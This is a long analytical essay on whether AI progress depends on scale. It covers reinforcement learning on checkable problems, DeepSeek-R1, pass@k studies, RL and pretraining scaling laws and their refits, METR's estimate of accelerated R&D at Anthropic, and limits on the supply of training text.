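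Measured gains from better data also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 web text. But the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in English and barely test knowledge of patents or code. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from choosing training text that better matches the benchmarks. This is a real gain for users who want the tested skills, but it isn't a general improvement in learning.

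In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, most changes to model design gave small gains, which some people have also cited as support for Beren's view. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, replied that they do not claim data fills the remaining gap. Their measure uses loss, whereas better data may mainly improve scores on particular tasks. The NanoGPT speedrun is evidence against Beren's view. Its contestants all use the same text, so the 2.3-fold improvement since January 2025 cannot have come from better data.

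Beren's view is plausible for benchmark scores but unproven for frontier models, whose developers rarely publish their training data. The distinction matters for forecasts because most of the collections in the 2019–2025 experiment are selections from the same web crawl, and curators can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. New data from experts can extend that progress, but it costs money. Beren estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had yearly revenue of around $1 billion, and thought most of it came from large AI laboratories.

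## Capability gained after pretraining

Better text improves the base model, but developers can also train a finished base model further to solve problems. Since late 2024, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, combined with long reasoning at run time, has produced some of the largest gains in mathematics, science and programming. These gains directly test the claim that scale is necessary, because developers can get them without a larger pretraining run.

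### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

This kind of training needs many problems and a program that can tell whether an answer is right. In mathematics, the program can compare the model's final number with the known one. In programming, it can run the model's code on test cases. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The model writes several separate attempts at one problem. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ.
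2. The checking program gives each attempt a mark, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It ignores how the model got there.
3. The training procedure compares each mark with the average for the group.
4. It shifts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) to train its R1 model. GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, which sets how strongly the procedure reinforces or discourages it:

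advantage = (mark − group average) / group standard deviation

If a model gets two of eight attempts right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving it in eight. The method therefore works best on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

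Reinforcement learning also depends on people to build the problems. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026), Kantrowitz reported that to teach a model to use banking websites, for example, trainers have to build a practice environment that covers almost every step a user might take. A product head at Scale AI told him that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. The product head also said that the skills carry over to new situations only to a limited extent.

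### Long reasoning at run time

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If a problem takes more steps than that allows, the model can write down intermediate results and use them later. To multiply 37 by 48, it can write 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 8 = 296, then add the two to get 1,776. It can also check a result or abandon an approach that isn't working. Developers don't have to program these behaviors, because reinforcement learning makes checking more probable if attempts that include it succeed more often.

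Every extra token requires more compute. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek made R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so a token takes about 74 billion operations. Another way to use run-time compute is to have the model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 was the first detailed public account of how such training works on a large model. In an experiment called R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning to V3's base model without first showing it examples of worked reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%, but used 64 times the run-time compute.

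To train R1 itself, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on readable solutions before and between rounds of reinforcement learning. The next table compares R1 with the ordinary chat version of V3.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
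| MMLU (broad exam) | 88.5% | 90.8% |

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have the same base model, so a larger pretraining run can't explain the difference. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and V3 already did well on it. DeepSeek later reported that R1's additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for V3.

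But the small additional cost depended on having a strong base model. When DeepSeek applied similar reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the model scored 47.0% on the AIME. The same model scored 72.6% when trained instead on solutions written by R1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3 was the real technical achievement and that R1 mostly built on existing methods, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. Amodei runs a competitor, but the smaller model's results fit his view.

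### New skills or latent ones

Reinforcement learning may teach a model new skills, or it may only make the model use existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, the base model limits the possible gains, and progress will eventually require better pretraining. Pachocki leans toward this view, describing post-training as a way to draw out what a model can do. He considers progress in pretraining the best guide to how AI is advancing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

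Yue and colleagues tested the idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave base models and trained models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

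In an invented example, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, its chance rises to 60% on four-fifths of the problems and falls to zero on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that trained models did much better than their base models with a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With a 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, the base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one comparison on AIME 2024, the base model alone solved 13% of the problems, and the trained model solved none that the base model missed.

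Researchers concluded that current methods mostly raise the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, and reduce the variety of solutions. With distillation, however, student models could learn solutions from a stronger teacher that their own base models didn't find.

One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, but they couldn't check every attempt. Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. On that stricter measure, the trained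 model stayed ahead of the base model on the AIME even with many attempts.

The training may also have been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems where the base model was already strong, the trained model's solutions still became less varied.

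The word "latent" can also be too broad to be useful. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write nearly any proof, but a skill that appears once in a trillion attempts has no practical use. If training raises the chance of success on a single attempt from 1% to 63%, the base model needs about 100 attempts to have the same chance of succeeding at least once, and its user also needs a way to recognise a correct answer.

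The experiments by Yue and colleagues are good evidence that short training on small open models mostly makes existing skills more reliable, though *ProRL* is good evidence that this isn't always true. Neither shows what happens in the much longer training at leading companies. But greater reliability is itself a large gain in capability, which counts against the claim that scale is necessary.

### Diminishing returns

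Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves. Khatri and colleagues measured them in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They fitted this formula to the share of test problems a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

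Suppose a hypothetical model has R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 chip-hours. It solves 40% of the problems after 1,000 chip-hours of training, 56% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000. A developer would therefore see rapid progress at 1,000 chip-hours but almost none by 100,000.

The team could fit the curve to the early part of a stable run and predict the rest, in one case up to 100,000 chip-hours. Most changes to the training method affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. A few raised the ceiling itself. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the last step of the network raised it from about 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. When a run levels off, the developer can therefore still make progress with a better method or a better base model, but not by extending the run.

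In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared the returns from reinforcement learning with those from run-time compute. He noted that raising a score from 20% to 80% commonly takes about 100 times as much run-time compute, especially on reasoning tests. In OpenAI's graph for its first reasoning model, o1, the score rose only half as steeply with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. At that slope, the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

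The slope may be shallow partly because answers grow longer during training. If the length of an answer grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number. This would halve the slope when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, even if each step helped as much as before.

Ord's broader explanation, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, is that reinforcement learning gives a model much less information per token than pretraining does. Developers had scaled up pretraining a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. During pretraining, the model can learn from every token. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94, it gets up to 2.8 bits per token, or 28,000 bits from 10,000 tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learns only whether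 its answer was right gets at most one bit.

The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, because many of the bits in web text concern spelling, names and turns of phrase, while the single bit concerns success at the task. But it helps explain why reinforcement learning works so much better on a good base model than from scratch. It also suggests that reinforcement learning could not stay cheap to scale up. When it cost 1% as much as pretraining, a developer could make it ten times larger for a small addition to the budget, but another tenfold increase would double the budget.

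### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's releases in 2025 show how much models gained at first from a little training after pretraining. GPT-4.5 appeared in February with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and many people found it disappointing. Yet when tmychow extrapolated from earlier models' benchmark scores in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it. It disappointed people because OpenAI and its competitors had found a less expensive way to improve their models.

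GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute. OpenAI has not published the figures, so this is an outside estimate.

According to Epoch AI, reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. As an illustration, it supposes that GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The new methods could then reach the same level with $20 million of pretraining and the same spending on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark.

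Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief scientist, published scores in December 2026 that support the same conclusion. He used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale.

| Model | AECI score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 |
| o1 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 149 |

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan noted that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, while GPT-4.5's is lower. This fits SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on GPT-4o's base model. If so, a much larger pretraining run added 10 points on the index and post-training added 22. The index partly reflects how closely the training resembled the benchmarks, so the difference in general usefulness may be smaller.

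Kaplan found the same with Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and suitable data to do so, and faced strong pressure from competitors. Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have continued the trend from earlier GPT models, would have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments and customers.

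Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, exceeding that of GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small share of the total. It cites one estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to equal it in eight months. A company could still expect more gains from post-training after that, but they would require more total training compute.

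### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models take, IT之家 reported. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that some took much less. He credited a large part of recent gains to better algorithms but said that compute remains an important foundation for research. McCandlish co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper with Kaplan.

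xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. More than a year later, Anthropic was still releasing leading models below that level. In 2025 the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

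McCandlish's statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that every large gain requires a larger training run than any before it, but it doesn't show that small runs are enough. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 170 times as large as Chinchilla's, and a developer limited to Chinchilla's compute might not get these results with any post-training method now available.

The word "most" also allows for important exceptions. Mythos, the model behind Anthropic's jump in capability in the spring of 2026, was larger than the company's Opus models, according to a leak that thezvi described in *AI #162*. If Mythos was one of the exceptions, scale may have mattered most for the year's largest advance. Smaller models may also have been trained on text generated by larger ones, in which case their compute figures may leave out the compute used for the larger models.

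Outsiders can't check the figures because Anthropic did not say which algorithms it had used or how much each had contributed, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) noted. Less than a month earlier, in a presentation for Anthropic's stock offering, co-founder Tom Brown told investors that the company's compute multipliers, another name for compute-equivalent gains, accumulate.

One slide showed the multiplier for pretraining on code rising at an increasing rate from July 2024 to October 2026. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reports that the vertical axis had no numbers and that a footnote described the points as internal approximations for illustration. Jacob Coxon, who says he left Anthropic over its direction, claimed that the company could already retrain Mythos with a fraction of the original compute. Because the axis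 has no numbers, people outside the company can't tell how small that fraction is.

The offering documents also report that "compute efficiency" rose more than fourfold between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. That figure measures revenue per unit of compute, not how much compute a model of a given ability needs.

### Whether progress at Anthropic doubled in pace

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal benchmark scores and training compute. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers "well-specified tasks", and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

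The main measurement behind this is the growth of AECI scores, which had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the public models alone could still be read as showing steady progress with a single jump at Mythos.

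METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If training compute grew at the same rate in both periods, it could still account for much of the ordinary pace of progress, but not for the doubling. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

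The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. Progress only doubled, so either they overestimated their gains or much of the work that sets the pace sped up far less.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests instead that each laboratory sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than because AI systems were increasingly speeding up their own development. METR's comparison with other developers gives this idea some support, since the acceleration was only 1.4-fold when METR included models from every company. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so much of its speed-up would fall in the earlier period and make the later one look less exceptional. METR suggested other explanations, such as earlier Anthropic scores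 that were too low or models less closely tuned to benchmarks.

If progress sped up partway through a baseline period, later progress can look like a new acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year until February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, and by 20 points a year after that. The average for March 2024 to October 2025 would be 14.2 points a year. An analyst who compared the following year with that average would find a 1.4-fold acceleration, although the pace had not changed since February 2025.

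The pace would have had to increase more than fivefold in February 2025 to produce the measured 1.9 in this way, which is hard to believe. A change late in 2025 would explain the number much more easily. The one-time reading is therefore plausible if Anthropic's reinforcement learning became large only in late 2025, but weak if most of the change came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The training compute figures that could settle this are not public.

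The two readings also lead to different predictions. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should speed up again as the assistants improve. If a change of method is the main cause, progress should settle at the new rate or slow down as reinforcement learning becomes expensive. *METR Time Horizons* took the second view for the industry as a whole and expected slower progress in 2026 or 2027. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic for the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the work.

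Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. The public case for a doubling is decent evidence that progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

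### One training run and a company's total compute

All these comparisons cover only the compute used to produce a particular model. A company also uses compute for experiments, for models it never releases and for answering customers' questions. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

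Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown even faster than OpenAI's, about fourfold a year compared with threefold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* lists Anthropic's 2025 compute spending as $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for running models.

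One run is small by comparison, on a rough calculation. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, or 1.4% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending for that quarter. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which would be 2 to 3 million such chips. If OpenAI could use them all at once, the run would take 1 to 1.5 days.

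Developers have made large gains in capability without record-setting training runs, which is fairly strong evidence that limiting the size of each run would not stop progress. McCandlish similarly warned that regulations that apply only above 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some capable models. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

There is much weaker evidence that capability can grow without an increase in a company's total compute. The new methods came from companies whose compute was growing several-fold a year, and they used some of it to run the experiments that led to those methods. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate attempts. If METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, run-time compute now contributes to research too, because Claude uses it when helping Anthropic's researchers.

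Run-time compute also limits what users get. A laboratory may accept the cost of 100 times more reasoning for an important proof, but a business with a million routine questions may not. If the supply of chips is fixed, more reasoning for customers leaves fewer chips for experiments. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has kept its total compute constant for long enough to show how quickly its models would improve without more.

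## Whether loss will keep falling as predicted

Reasoning training raised test scores a great deal while the loss of the underlying base models barely changed. The case for larger pretraining runs rests on the loss curve itself, and it is usually short: loss has fallen smoothly as compute has grown, so it will go on falling. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The scaling law describes how loss really depends on parameters and text, and doesn't just fit the runs that researchers happened to do.
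2. The same law holds for runs far larger than those.
3. Today's loss is still well above the floor.
4. Developers will have the compute and the text to continue.

In the Chinchilla formula, loss keeps falling as parameters and training text increase, so the practical question is how far it will fall and at what cost.

### What more compute buys

A developer with a fixed budget can buy more parameters only by training on less text, because C = 6 × N × D. The best split is the one at which shifting a little compute either way no longer lowers the loss. For the Chinchilla formula, this happens when

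α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best split, the penalty for limited size is therefore always β/α, or 0.82, times the penalty for limited text. As the budget grows, both penalties must then shrink by the same factor.

Suppose the compute budget grows tenfold, the number of parameters by a factor n and the number of tokens by a factor d. Then n × d = 10 and n^0.34 = d^0.28, which gives n ≈ 2.8 and d ≈ 3.5. Both n^0.34 and d^0.28 are about 1.42, so each penalty falls to 1/1.42 of its old value, and about 70% of the reducible loss remains.

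Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the general rule:

reducible loss ∝ 1/C^γ, where γ = α × β/(α + β)

With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, γ is 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)). The next table applies the rule to Chinchilla's predicted loss.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
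|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.94 | |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.81 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.78 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 1.75 | 0.03 |

Reducing loss further can become too expensive even if the loss curve stays smooth. If a training run costs $100 million, then at constant prices and with the same methods, a run with half the reducible loss costs about $9 billion, and one with a quarter of it costs more than $800 billion.

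### Loss against compute and loss against time

The scaling law gives loss as a function of compute. How fast loss falls each year also depends on how quickly developers enlarge their training runs and improve their methods. If a better method acts like extra compute, the yearly fall depends on the product of the two growth rates.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Reducible loss left after a year | Time to halve it |
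|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 68% | 1.8 years |
| 4 times | none | 81% | 3.3 years |
| none | 3 times | 84% | 4.1 years |
| none | none | 100% | never |

The fourfold growth in compute is Kim and colleagues' rate for pretraining, and the threefold gain from methods is Ho and colleagues' rounded estimate from 2024. All four rows use the same scaling law, so a flat stretch on a graph of loss against time doesn't show that the law has failed, nor does a steep one show that returns to compute have improved. For example, thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then fell sharply.

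### What theory explains

Nobody has proved that the loss on real text must follow the Chinchilla formula. Hoffmann and colleagues derived part of it, the split into an irreducible loss and two penalties, which is true by definition. They then assumed that each penalty is a power law that depends on only one variable.

For that step, Hoffmann and colleagues relied on the theory of simpler cases, such as networks with only two layers. That theory suggests exponents of one half, which would make γ 0.25, so halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute. With the fitted exponents, it would take about 90 times the compute, so the theory suggests the shape of the curve but greatly underestimates the compute needed.

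Other theories offer possible explanations for power laws. Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) models text as a set of separate facts, a few very common and most rare, and assumes that a learner gets a fact right once it has seen it. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to 1/k^(1 + a). After n examples, the learner has typically seen the facts whose frequency is above 1/n, and its error from the remaining facts is proportional to 1/n^(a/(1 + a)). If a is 0.39, the exponent is 0.28, the same as Chinchilla's exponent for the amount of training text.

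This is a believable explanation for a smooth curve, because the enormous number of small things the learner picks up average out. It also implies that the curve would break if very rare facts followed a different pattern from moderately rare ones. The exponent would change once the learner reached the very rare facts, and smaller runs would not have shown the change.

### Two fits that were wrong

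Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most extra compute into parameters also came from a fitted law. They estimated that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73 (0.88 before an adjustment), while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated about C^0.50. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found the reasons for the difference by repeating the original experiment and correcting it one step at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. The exponents below are for web text.

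| Training setup | Exponent for model size | Growth in best size for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' setup, reproduced | 0.835 | 320 times |
| Counting the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 131 times |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 64 times |
| Matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 52 times |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 31 times |

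Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation in the last layer, which is a small part of the total for a large model but can be most of it for a very small one. Their warmup, the opening period in which the parameter updates gradually get larger, was so long that small models reached their best point before it ended. They also updated the parameters only once every half a million tokens, which gave small models too few updates. Each mistake mainly distorted the results of small runs, which in turn distorted the fitted law's predictions for large ones.

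Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the error in Kaplan and colleagues' advice on a different cause, the schedule by which updates shrink later in training. Porian and colleagues found that the schedule made little difference to the exponent, so Hoffmann's team had corrected the advice without knowing why it was wrong.

The same corrections lowered loss substantially in small runs but only slightly in larger ones. Poorly tuned small models therefore make a loss curve look too steep, and a forecaster who extends it will predict too low a loss for the next large run.

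Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct, simulated results for 20 models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, and left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. Fitting a power law to these results gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73.

They also explained a disagreement about how loss depends on compute. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a law with no floor, in which the whole loss is proportional to 1/C^0.057, where C is compute. That law fits small models well. But if it held from Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 onwards, ten times the compute would reduce the loss to 1.70 and a hundred times would reduce it to 1.49, far below the floor in the Chinchilla formula. Two laws can therefore agree closely on past training runs but give incompatible forecasts for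 future ones.

The Chinchilla formula turned out to have the wrong constants. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, four researchers at Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original results from a published graph by reading each point's position and colour, then fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early because of a mistake, which the original team confirmed. Rounding added to the error, since shortening the exponent for text from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

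The 2022 paper had contained a warning sign. It reported that one of its exponents lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Estimating it that precisely would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and the team had done fewer than 500.

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponents for parameters and text | 0.34 and 0.28 | 0.35 and 0.37 |
| Reducible loss left after ten times the compute | 70% | 66% |
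| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 90 times | 49 times |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Further fall from 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The refit estimates that each tenfold increase in compute is more effective, but it also puts the floor higher, which leaves less loss to remove. Over this range, the higher floor has the larger effect. The two versions differ by less than 2% in the loss they predict for Chinchilla, but by about a quarter in the reduction they predict from a hundredfold larger run.

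Even with well-fitted constants, the formula errs in a regular way. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested its assumption that the penalties for limited size and limited text simply add up. In 404 runs from an earlier project and 134 of their own, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects could explain. The Chinchilla formula was accurate in the middle of the range but not for models with very little or very much text for their size. The team at Meta added one constant, k, to allow for the interaction:

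L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The team then fitted both formulas to smaller runs and used them to predict the loss of larger ones. On three runs with roughly ten times the compute of any in the team's main set, the Chinchilla formula was off by 5.2% on average and the new one by 0.7%. The extra constant helped much less on seven large runs from the earlier project, where the errors were 2.5% for the Chinchilla formula and 2.3% for the new one.

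An error of 2.5% is a good result for predicting total loss, but it is large compared with the gain from more compute. At a loss of 1.94, a 2.5% error is 0.05, about two-thirds of the reduction that ten times the compute would bring, and a 5.2% error is larger than that reduction. The formula is even less reliable as a guide to allocating compute. Videau and colleagues found that at frontier scale, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs by a factor of 100 between the two formulas.

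### Curves that bend

A law can also fit every past run and fail later because the curve changes slope. Ethan Caballero and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), proposed a formula for such cases. On a graph with logarithmic axes, it looks like straight segments joined by smooth arcs. With one break, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of error, x is the scale of the run and a is the floor. The slope is c₀ before the break and c₀ + c₁ after it. The break comes at scale d, and f sets how gradual it is. The formula fits many kinds of network and task, though partly because each break adds three constants to adjust.

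An invented example shows how little warning a developer might get. Suppose the exponent drops from 0.155 to 0.05 at scale d, and f is 0.5. For a run a tenth of that size, the reducible loss is 0.05% higher than the old law predicts, which is too little to notice. At d, it is only 4% higher. At 100 times d, it is 62% higher, and most of the expected gain has not occurred.

Real results show some sign of curvature. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted straight lines separately to the first, middle and last thirds of their best runs and got different projections, but left the matter to later work. Porian and colleagues also saw some curvature, though with properly tuned runs, the best losses were still fairly consistent with a power law that levels off at a floor. This is weak evidence of a break, because an ordinary power law with a floor also bends on a log-log graph unless the researcher subtracts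 exactly the right floor.

### The unknown floor

Estimates of the floor depend on how researchers fit the curve. The Chinchilla refit raised the estimate from 1.69 to 1.82, which cut the further reduction in loss that seemed possible for Chinchilla by about a third.

Pearce and Song point out that a lower bound on loss can come from the limits of the learning method as well as from the task, so the fitted floor may also reflect more than the unpredictability of text. If part of it comes from the transformer or its training, a better method could reach a lower loss.

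The floor also depends on how much earlier text a model can read. A murderer's name that is unpredictable from the previous page of a novel may be nearly certain from the previous ten chapters. In 1990, the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg used Claude Shannon's measurements of how predictable English is to suggest that characters keep getting easier to predict as the reader sees more of the preceding text. Chinchilla could use at most 2,048 tokens, so its floor is higher than that of a model that reads a whole book, even on the same text.

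In OpenAI's account of its own loss measurements, Jakub Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the loss floor, with each small gain there bringing a larger leap in intelligence. The slowdown follows from the shape of the curve, but the larger leaps are a conjecture about how loss relates to skill, which a loss curve alone can't confirm.

### The supply of text

The scaling law applies only while developers can keep adding fresh text. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates that the indexed web holds about 400 trillion tokens of usable public human-written text, about 27 times what Meta used to train Llama 3. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on all of it would have 20 trillion parameters and take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train. According to the paper, public text can't sustain scaling beyond this decade.

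*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites 2028 as the date when the stock of text would run out, or as early as 2026 if developers overtrain their models, which means using far more than 20 tokens of text per parameter. At 200 tokens per parameter, a run would use the whole stock at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a tenth of the compute needed at 20. A developer who started with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and increased compute fourfold a year would reach that point in less than three years, compared with four and a half at 20 tokens per parameter.

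These dates depend on training runs continuing to grow. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that its runs, at least, have grown more slowly than the forecasts assumed. A run of that size uses about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, less than 5% of the stock, and about 14% even at 200 tokens per parameter. Developers rarely publish how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them is to the limit.

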